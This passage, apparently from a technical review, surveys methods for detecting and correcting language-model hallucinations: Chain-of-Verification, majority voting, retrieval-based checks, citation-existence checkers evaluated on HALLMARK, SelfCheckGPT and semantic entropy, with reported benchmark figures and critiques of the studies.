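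Training a model to verify itself can similarly reduce its right answers along with its wrong ones. In *Do I Really Know?*, one version of this training cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 43.2% to 26.7% of questions and its right answers from 49.7% to 44.0%.

### Spending the same calls on a vote

A method that calls the model several times has several chances to reach the right answer, so a gain over a single call does not show that verification questions are the best use of the extra calls. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should compare self-correction with majority voting using the same amount of compute. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the system draws several samples and keeps the most common answer, without asking the model to review any of them.

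This comparison was made for multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on GSM8K with one response.

| Responses | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The original debate paper compared its method with a vote over three responses, and debate looked slightly better. When both methods used the same number of responses, voting did clearly better.

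Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier experiments had overstated self-correction by using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the system could never change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with this help, but fell to 38.1% after one round of review without it. GPT-4's score fell less without the help, from 82.0% to 79.5%.

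Other experiments began with a poor prompt. In one task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly require it to use them all. Self-correction, which took seven calls, raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the share to 75.1%. The GPQA scores in CorrectBench may reflect a similar weakness in the starting prompt.

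Huang and colleagues did not test Chain-of-Verification, but the results of Samanta and colleagues allow a rough comparison with voting. On the five tests for which they report a vote over ten samples, the eight models averaged 40.6% with a single solution, 43.0% with Chain-of-Verification and 48.3% with the vote. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chain-of-Verification, which used only five to seven calls against the vote's ten. In the GSM8K results, however, six votes gave three-quarters of the improvement that nine did.

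The two GPT-OSS models were an exception. Chain-of-Verification averaged 51.7% with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger, compared with 44.5% and 48.5% for voting. This may be because the experiment limited each solution to 2,048 tokens. If a model reached the limit before giving its answer, extra samples would have been cut off too, while a revision would have given it room to finish. If this guess is right, this is another case in which the gain came from a second attempt and not from the verification questions.

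Voting is also limited to short answers that a program can match. Ten biographies of the same person will differ in wording and in the facts they include, so no version will be the most common. A system could compare them claim by claim, as SelfCheckGPT does, but that is more complicated than counting votes.

### Recalling a fact and repairing an argument

These results contradict the original ones less directly than they may seem to. Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning and accepted that self-correction might work elsewhere. They also used review prompts that were much vaguer than verification questions. They typically told the model to review its previous answer and find problems with it, which implies that the answer has problems.

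In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. They made an exception for tasks that are unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers can be split into separate parts, and gave Chain-of-Verification as an example.

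Each name in a list of politicians born in New York is a separate claim, so the model can check Clinton's birthplace without knowing who else is on the list. A mistake about Clinton does not affect the check on Bloomberg. The steps of a calculation, however, depend on one another. A verification call that includes the earlier steps also includes any errors in them, but without those steps the model may not have enough information to answer.

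An example from Tie and colleagues shows the second problem. A customer and her friend are buying a cake that costs 6 euros. The customer has a five-dollar bill, and a euro is worth $1.25. The draft correctly concluded that the friend must add 2 euros. A verification question then asked whether the cake cost 6 euros. The model was given only that question and replied that it could not tell without more context. The price was an assumption of the problem, not a fact the model could recall. The final answer was still right, but the question had not checked any part of the draft. Samanta and colleagues also gave the model only the verification question, which may help explain the eight-point loss on MathQA word problems.

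Still, the distinction between recall and reasoning does not fit all the results. In both experiments, Chain-of-Verification helped on competition mathematics and hurt on CommonsenseQA, which depends more on everyday knowledge than on long arguments. High starting accuracy could explain part of that loss. The multiple-choice format, which open questions about birthplaces don't share, may explain more. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA often seem somewhat relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them.

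### Answering the questions from documents

If the system looks up the answer to a verification question, the check is no longer limited to what the model learned in training, but it depends on whether the search finds the right document and whether the model reads it correctly.

CorrectBench includes a method of this kind called RARR, in which the model writes questions about its draft, searches the web for the answers and revises the draft. On HotpotQA, RARR gained 4.7 points and Chain-of-Verification gained 2.3. On CommonsenseQA, RARR gained 0.6 points, while Chain-of-Verification lost 1.4. On the answers that Tie and colleagues had sorted in advance, RARR fixed 47.1% of the wrong ones and spoiled 4.5% of the right ones, compared with 40.8% and 7.5% for Chain-of-Verification. By the formula above, looking things up raises the break-even accuracy from about 84% to about 91%.

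Kamoi and colleagues object to this kind of comparison, citing RARR as one example. A system that can search while checking could also have searched before writing, so some of the gain comes from the search rather than the check. To separate the two, researchers need to compare search plus checking with search alone.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026; first presented at a conference in August 2025) reports such a comparison for engineering questions. Its system, CoVe-RAG+, searches technical standards, design files and simulation reports by meaning and keyword, then drafts an answer from what it finds. It writes a verification question for each claim, answers it from the documents and gives that answer a confidence score. If the score is too low, the system retrieves more documents and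 tries again. It marks any claims it could not verify in the final answer and attaches a list of the evidence.

The reported FActScores are 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the two combined. The 28% improvement Joseph describes is the gain over Chain-of-Verification. The gain over retrieval alone, which is the fairer comparison, is about 17%.

These scores are identical to three that Dhuliawala and colleagues had published for Llama 65B's biographies: 55.9 for the unchecked draft, 60.8 for the joint variant and 71.4 for factor+revise. Joseph used different questions and a different system, so an exact match on all three would be a remarkable coincidence. Joseph's paper also calls one of its models "LLaMA 2 65B", although that size belonged to the first generation of Llama. Without an explanation, the scores are not good evidence that the combination works.

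In a separate evaluation, five mechanical engineers rated 100 answers for factual accuracy. The combined system averaged 4.6 out of 5 and Chain-of-Verification averaged 3.8, but the engineers did not rate retrieval alone, so their ratings cannot show whether the combined system improves on it. The error analysis attributes 8% of the mistakes to outdated standards, which checking against the same documents would not reveal.

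Retrieval may also make checks more useful for reasoning. *SAFE* (2026) describes a verifier that compares each step of an argument with the evidence while the model is still writing. The verifier improved accuracy on questions that require several linked facts, and did better on average than self-verification. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Advice on how to correct a step helped more than an explanation of what was wrong with it.

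### Long factual answers by recent models

Chain-of-Verification had its strongest original results on biographies and other long factual texts, but few tests on such texts seem to use models from 2025 or 2026. *SERC* (2026) tests a different correction method on biographies with FActScore, but it uses Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, two fairly small models from 2024. It also measures the share of the original facts that survive correction, which is a useful check for selective deletion.

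*FactCorrector* (2026) tests a somewhat newer model, GPT-OSS, along with versions of Llama, Mixtral and Granite. The researchers corrected long answers to questions originally from Reddit. Their method reached the highest factual precision on Llama and Mixtral and the second highest on the other two. To test whether it leaves good answers alone, they also gave it answers that were already true and measured how closely the "corrected" text matched them.

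Differences in scoring make it hard to compare new results with old ones. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's way of extracting claims suits biographies but does not carry over to other subjects. A later measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and takes the surrounding sentences into account. The two measures can therefore give the same text different scores, even if every judgement about its facts is correct.

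## Checking whether a cited work exists

A cited paper or book either exists or does not, and a search can usually settle the question. Checking a claim in a biography often takes judgement, because a source may support only part of it. Invented references are therefore the clearest case of fabricated content, and a good case for comparing questioning the model with looking up the answer.

Invented references are also common. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) looked up all 69,557 references that ten commercial models gave him in four academic fields. The share he classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which invented a larger share than its predecessor. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) report in *HALLMARK* that the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning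 conference.

### Asking the model who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tried to detect invented references without any outside source. They compared direct questions, which ask whether the work exists, with indirect questions, which ask for a detail about it, in this case who wrote it. The idea came from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask what the suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun.

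One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answers yes when asked whether this paper exists. When asked who wrote it, the model lists Mark Braverman and three others in one session, Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in a third. In a further prompt, the model receives two of the lists and has to give their overlap as a percentage. No name appears in more than one list, so the average overlap is 0% and the method classifies the title as invented. The third answer is not arbitrary, though, because Rao and Yehudayoff wrote a real book called *Communication Complexity and Applications*.

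Like factored verification, the method puts each question in a separate call. But it compares the answers with one another instead of with a draft, so it works even when the draft gives only a title.

In the experiment, six models available in 2023 each produced 1,000 titles, five for each of 200 computer-science topics. The researchers searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as real if the search returned any results. Four computer scientists labelled 100 of the titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99 of them. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%.

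The researchers asked the direct question in three wordings, sampled ten answers to each, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. They asked the indirect question three times. For GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUROC of 0.878 and the best direct question had 0.887. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect question did better than any direct one. Averaging the two kinds of score gave the best result for every model, but no method worked well on the three weakest models.

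The indirect question fails when the model gives the same wrong names each time. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it all three times to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Many invented titles combine or extend real ones, which makes this consistent error more likely.

The indirect question can also fail on a real paper if the model does not know who wrote it, which seems to be a serious problem for recent work. Kim and colleagues gave three newer models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked who wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the authors for 29% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 10% and GPT-5.1 for none. A model that guesses will probably name different people each time, so the indirect question would wrongly reject many of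 these papers.

In the 2023 experiment, putting all the questions to GPT-4 cost about $74 for 1,000 titles, or 7.4 cents each, while a Bing search cost 2.5 cents. Agrawal and colleagues used the Bing results to grade the model's answers. They called their own methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and said that a curated publication index would be more accurate. They wanted to learn about hallucination in general, including cases where no index exists.

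Repeated citations can also help filter out invented works, without any questions about authorship. In Naser's data, works that a model cited in at least two runs of the same prompt were real 88.9% of the time, and works that at least three models cited were real 95.6% of the time. This filter probably favours famous works, since models are most likely to agree on those.

### How HALLMARK tests citation checkers

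*HALLMARK*, first released in July 2026, is a set of 2,526 references for testing programs that check citations. Each reference has separate fields, including title, authors, year and place of publication. The 1,036 genuine entries are mostly papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the 1,490 false entries by altering genuine ones, for example by changing "Attention Is All You Need" to "Attention Is All You Want". They wrote some others by hand to evade particular checks and used language models to generate more. Another 108 came from documented cases.

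The labelling was difficult even with databases available. A later audit found 52 real papers among the entries the researchers had marked as false. A majority vote of three language models was right on only about a third of those 52 papers.

The main comparison used 513 genuine and 606 false entries. Twelve language models judged each entry in a single call without searching. In the agentic systems, a model could run up to five lookups before deciding. Kim and colleagues also tested a program that checks only the DOI, a permanent identifier that many papers have. They included their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater, which compares an entry's fields with records in several databases.

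The table shows some of the results. The detection rate is the share of false entries that a system flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine entries that it flagged. Costs are estimates from list prices in May 2026. An asterisk marks times and costs measured on a second set of entries.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Median seconds per entry | Cost per 1,000 entries |
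|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% | – | $0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 11.0* | at least $3.30* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 2.4 | $5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 7.3 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | $1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 7.4 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 96.7% | 47.8% | 9.2* | $5.61* |
| Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% | 9.6 | $13.25 |
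| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | – | $0 |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | – | – |

The scores for bibtex-updater are probably too high, because the researchers developed it alongside the benchmark. They treat its scores as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. Commercial models' scores also change over time. With the same model name, prompt and entries, Sonnet 4.6 detected 78.1% of the false references in May 2026 and 91.6% in September.

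### Why extra lookups raised false alarms

Kim and colleagues conclude that agentic checking costs two to five times as much as a single call without proportional gains, though their own cost estimates range from 2.2 to 4.4 times. In the May runs, giving Sonnet 4.6 access to bibtex-updater raised its detection rate from 78.1% to 99.0%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 12.7% to 43.1%.

The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. No database is complete, so this rule wrongly flags many real papers. To measure the rule's effect on its own, the researchers searched three databases for every title and applied fixed rules to the results. Flagging a reference when any database lacked it gave a false-alarm rate of 72.9%. Flagging it only when all three lacked it cut that rate to 4.9%, but the share of false entries detected fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, because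 many of them had the title of a real paper. Bibtex-updater therefore also checks whether an entry contradicts the record it finds.

False alarms matter so much because most references are genuine. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 references, 20 of them false, a 2% rate that the researchers consider realistic. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 4.6 on its own would flag about 18 of the false references and 158 of the genuine ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right. About one in 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be right, and about one in four from bibtex-updater. A person has to review every flag because each is a possible accusation against an author.

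That review probably costs far more than the model calls. Checking a paper with 50 references would cost about 15 cents with Sonnet 4.6 alone and 66 cents with its agentic version. Kim and colleagues report that rule-based lookup is cheaper still, by two to three orders of magnitude, but it isn't necessarily faster. The fastest rate they measured for bibtex-updater was 2.4 seconds per entry, about the same as a single call to Opus 4.7.

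They think a language model makes sense as the main verifier only when false references are common, as in a queue of suspicious papers or an author's check of a draft, or when people will review the flags anyway and a missed fake would do serious harm. For screening a conference's submissions, they recommend a rule-based tool. Where detection matters most, they suggest an agentic system or DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 is hard to justify from their own table, since Sonnet 4.6 caught slightly more false references with less than a quarter of the false-alarm rate.

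### When a lookup makes the questions unnecessary

A separate test used 341 journal references that ChatGPT had produced for an earlier study and that its researchers had checked by hand. Kim and colleagues did not construct these references, so the results are better evidence of how bibtex-updater performs elsewhere. It flagged all 139 references to works that did not exist. From memory, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 96% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 34.5%. Sonnet also had a slightly lower false-alarm rate than bibtex-updater, 5.8% against 7.6%. A good model can therefore do nearly as well as a database on older journal articles.

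The difference is much larger for recent papers. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged about 60% to 89% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because they treated unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. A database has no training cutoff, although new papers can take weeks or months to appear in it.

If a reliable index covers the kind of work cited, there is little reason to ask the model whether the work exists. A model can still help with entries the lookup can't settle. In the last system in the table, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6. This limited how many real papers the model could wrongly flag. The combined system detected 99.0% of the false entries and kept false alarms to 3.7%.

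### What a lookup cannot settle

A search can miss a work that exists. Naser used a second model with web search to re-check 75 references that he could not confirm in three databases, and it judged eight of them to be real. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a much larger search, which matched 95.1% of references in published papers. After a language model removed entries that were probably not academic references, 2.33% remained unmatched. The study counts only the rise in unmatched references above the level before language models as evidence of hallucination, and does not label individual references as fake.

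Database coverage is worse outside journals and conferences. Kim and colleagues left books, chapters and websites, about a third of the original references, out of the ChatGPT test because database tools could not resolve them. In biomedicine, bibtex-updater could not confirm or reject 71% of genuine papers. Human checkers can search more flexibly. For *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of 2,950 computational-linguistics papers, they followed any link or identifier in the reference and then searched the web for the title. If they found only a similar work, they counted the reference as hallucinated when at least two key details did not match.

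The software around the database can introduce errors too. A blocked or failed request looks like a missing record if the program does not distinguish between them. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) evaluates a checker that uses a language model to extract the title and other fields before searching, and reports that this extraction step makes the checker's results vary from run to run.

Checkers must also decide whether to flag a real work cited with wrong details. In one of *HALLMARK*'s test sets, about 27% of the false entries are real works with errors such as the wrong conference. When the researchers counted flags on these entries as false positives, bibtex-updater alone overtook its combination with Sonnet 4.6. Conferences also define hallucinated references differently. ICML 2026 counts a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title can be found, while ICLR 2026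 also included references with badly wrong details.

A database record does not show whether the work supports the claim that cites it, and *HALLMARK* does not test this. The gap between how often cited works exist and how often they support the claim can be large, as the *HalluHard* results for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search showed. To find unsupported claims, a checker has to obtain the source and compare it with the claim. That comparison usually needs a language model, which can also make mistakes.

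## Measuring disagreement between repeated answers

Most facts have no index that a program can search, and a system may have no document to check an answer against. The system can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Disagreement is a sign of confabulation, but this method cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every answer.

### Comparing each sentence with other samples

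*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies this idea to long texts and illustrates it with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability because its training text contains so much about Messi. After "John Smith is a", no profession is much more probable than the others, so the model may write a different one each time.

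To check a passage, the system samples 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. For each sentence in the original, it asks a language model, once per sample, whether the sample supports that sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If 15 answers are "no" and 5 are "yes", the sentence scores 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues also tried ways of making the comparison that take less computation. One uses a small model trained to recognise contradictions between two texts. Another only counts words, and treats a sentence as suspect if it contains a word that rarely appears in the samples.

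For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. They judged 27% accurate, 33% to have minor errors and 40% entirely wrong. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a check's precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 73 for finding false sentences and 27 for finding true ones, because those are the percentages of false and true sentences in the test. The last column shows the correlation between the average scores for whole passages and the annotators' scores, where 100 would be perfect.

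| Method | False sentences | True sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Word counts in samples | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Contradiction with samples | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Asking a model about samples | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| Asking a model about Wikipedia | 93.6 | 73.1 | 85.9 |

In the last row, the model compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. This was hardly better than using the samples for finding false sentences, but clearly better for finding true ones. One reason may be that a true sentence can lack support in the samples. If a passage mentions a minor prize and the other 20 passages leave it out, the sentence looks suspect even if the person won it. This may also explain why SelfCheckGPT left so few facts in the biographies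 when Dhuliawala and colleagues compared it with Chain-of-Verification.

An average passage has eight sentences, so asking a model to compare each sentence with each of 20 samples requires 160 comparisons, on top of the 20 calls that produce the samples. Using only four samples lowered the correlation from 78.3 to 76.5, so most of the benefit came from the first few samples.

### Grouping answers by meaning

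SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence. For a question with a short answer, it is simpler to measure how much the repeated answers vary. The standard measure is entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and increases as the probability is shared more evenly among several.

Entropy calculated directly over a model's answers is misleading because it treats every wording as a different answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the model is 90% sure of Paris, but the entropy over wordings is still 0.94. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers it to 0.33.

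Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answers' meanings. To calculate it, the system first draws several answers to the question. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers the question above.

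Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the ones they were checking, to decide entailment. It labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. They checked the two-way test against 300 generated answers that they had labelled by hand, and it was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, so it doesn't have to compare every pair of answers. If none match, it starts a new group.

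### Calculating semantic entropy

Let *p*(*c*) be the probability of group *c*. The semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where the sum covers all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In the count-based version, *p*(*c*) is the share of the answers in the group. Suppose a model answers the question about sotorasib's target ten times. Seven answers mean G12C, two mean G12D and one means G12V, another KRAS mutation. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats. If all ten answers meant G12C, the entropy would be zero.

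If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy over wordings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether they all mean G12C or each names a different mutation. The next table shows how semantic entropy distinguishes such cases.

| How ten answers split by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

An even split between two answers has lower semantic entropy than the sotorasib example, although its most common answer has only half the votes instead of seven in ten. Semantic entropy measures how scattered the answers are, which is not quite the same as the chance that the most common answer is wrong.

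The likelihood-weighted version also uses the model's probabilities for its answers. Long answers have low probabilities just because they contain many tokens, so Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, then counts as 0.95 rather than 0.36. The researchers acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification.

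Suppose that, after the adjustment, the seven G12C answers have a probability of 0.9 each, the two G12D answers 0.6 each and the G12V answer 0.5. The group totals are then 6.3, 1.2 and 0.5. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the method divides each total by their sum, 8.0, to get 0.79, 0.15 and 0.06. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.65 nats because the model gave higher probabilities to its most common answer.

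Many commercial providers do not give customers access to their models' token probabilities. Customers can still use the count-based version with these models because it needs only the text of the answers.

### The first large test

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took questions from five existing datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia articles, biomedicine, Google searches and simple arithmetic problems, giving 30 combinations of dataset and model. For each combination, they drew ten answers to each of 400 questions. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the model's best answer, drawn at low temperature, matched the reference answer.

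Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's internal activations. P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true, scored 0.698, even though the prompt included the model's sampled answers and up to 20 labelled examples. The count-based version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the likelihood-weighted one, and semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

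One of the biomedical questions was what the protein STARD10 does. Llama 2 70B answered that it inhibits the mTOR pathway, which regulates cell growth. In further samples, the model answered that the protein affects cell movement, the exchange of DNA during cell division, or the breakdown of fats. The reference answer is that it transports lipids, so only the last was close. Each answer sounded plausible on its own, and only comparing them revealed the problem.

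The AUROC counts every wrong answer as an error to detect, including those the model gives consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a large part of all errors, because the probe did worse even though it could in principle learn to detect other kinds. This inference is less secure, because the probe had only 400 training examples from each question set and may have done worse for lack of data.

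The models also had to answer from memory. The researchers withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when they could read them. The results may not apply to systems that retrieve documents before answering.

### When the grouping goes wrong

Semantic entropy depends on the entailment test, and Farquhar and colleagues give an example where this causes an error. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1 October 1998". Of the three further samples they print, two gave the same date and one gave only the year. All of these answers were consistent with the reference answer, 1998. But the full date entails the year and not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups. The two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.64 nats, and the method wrongly classified the answer as a confabulation.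 Entropy over wordings gave the right result because the wordings were nearly identical.

Longer answers make such mismatches more likely. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on questions about a passage. Count-based semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so right answers tended to get higher entropy scores than wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to long answers usually differing slightly in meaning, which makes strict groups uninformative. Uninformative groups would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.34.

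On the same answers, a measure that allows partial similarity reached 0.82. It gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, treats the answers as points in a network, and estimates how many clusters the network contains. If every similarity were either 0 or 1, the 7–2–1 split would count as three clusters. With partial similarity, an answer that mostly agrees with another adds only a fraction of a cluster.

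Comparing answers is also difficult in mathematics. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) note in *SelfCheck-Eval* that two solutions can share nearly every step and end with different answers, or take different routes to the same one. They tested several sampling-based checks on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the AIME competition. The checks were good at detecting wrong solutions, but 86% of the solutions were wrong or flawed, so a check that flagged every solution would also have scored well. The checks struggled to recognise correct solutions, and training the checking models on mathematical data did not solve the problem.

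Word overlap is a much cruder measure than semantic entropy, but it can work better on calculations. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested two small models on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and found AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.84 for word overlap, compared with 0.61 and 0.64 for count-based semantic entropy. Likelihood-weighted semantic entropy performed at chance. However, the researchers compared whole solutions. A system that extracted the final number from each solution could group the answers without an entailment test.

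### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph contains many claims, so two paragraphs about the same person will rarely entail each other. Regenerating each sentence doesn't help much, because the model may write about the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. This difference in topic doesn't show whether the model is uncertain about the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues solve this by turning each claim back into questions. A language model first splits the text into separate claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might have answered, and the original model answers each question three times in as few words as possible. The system calculates the count-based entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averages over the six questions. The entropy for a question is zero if all four agree, 0.56 nats if one differs,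 and 1.39 nats if all four differ.

This method resembles Chain-of-Verification, but it asks each question several times and produces a score instead of a revised text. The prompt omits the claim but includes the text before it, so earlier errors can still influence the answers. The method also uses a looser entailment rule, which groups two answers together if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would have put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same group. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the system assigns the maximum uncertainty.

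For the test, GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers judged 45 of the 150 claims in them to be false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) adapted to long texts, and did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. When the system rejected up to a fifth of the claims, starting with the most suspect, semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy on the rest. Beyond that, P(True) was slightly ahead. With only 45 false claims, small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

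The researchers found that the questions were the main source of errors. For example, the claim that a painter was born in Lyon might lead to the question of where the painter grew up. If the family had moved to Paris, correct answers would make a true claim look doubtful. The method also requires many model calls. If the system draws each answer in a separate call, a claim takes two calls for the questions and 18 for the answers. A biography in this test was about 440 characters long and contained seven claims, so checking it took around 140 calls.

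### Rephrasing the question as well

Repeated sampling varies only the random choice of tokens. If a question's wording steers the model towards one answer, all the samples may agree for that reason alone. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, try to prevent this by rephrasing the question. A model writes three paraphrases, and the system discards any that differ too much or too little from the original. It then draws eight answers to each paraphrase and measures the entropy of all 24 together.

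The researchers also changed the grouping. Their software first merges identical answers and those with very similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then uses an entailment model and finally reconsiders the borderline pairs. The table gives the AUROC with each change alone and with both, using 500 questions from each dataset. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, which the model could read in the first two rows but not in the next two.

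| Test and model | Semantic entropy | With rephrasing | With new grouping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passages, Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with passages, Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD from memory, Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD from memory, Qwen3 14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA from memory, Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
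| TriviaQA from memory, Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

Rephrasing alone improved the result in three rows and worsened it in the other three, while the new grouping improved all six. With the new grouping, rephrasing made a clear difference only for Qwen3 14B answering from memory, where it added about five points. Rephrasing also cannot help when the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording, as ChatGPT did with the list of New York politicians.

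Ordinary semantic entropy also performed much worse when the models could read the passages. Tong and colleagues attribute the low scores to the rarity of hallucinations, but AUROC does not depend directly on how common errors are. The remaining errors seem at least as likely to have been of a different kind, since a model may misread a passage the same way every time.

### Weaker results on other models and tasks

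Semantic entropy has done much worse in some later comparisons than in the original test. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six checks on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using five samples per question. Semantic entropy should be higher for wrong answers, but it was slightly higher for right ones. Even after Cherif reversed the scores, the AUROC was only 0.527, while a simpler measure of agreement between the samples reached 0.638.

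Cherif explains that the small models often repeated the same common misconceptions when they were wrong but phrased their correct answers in more varied ways. A third of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of such misconceptions, so the test elicited many consistent errors by design. The models were also far smaller than those most people use, so the result is better evidence about very small models than about the method in general.

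*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it is a larger comparison. It tested 16 checks on 17 sets of questions and tasks, using two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and drawing five samples for each input. The table averages the published AUROCs over the four models. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how improbable an answer's tokens were under the model that wrote it, so it needs no further samples.

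| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Word overlap between samples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
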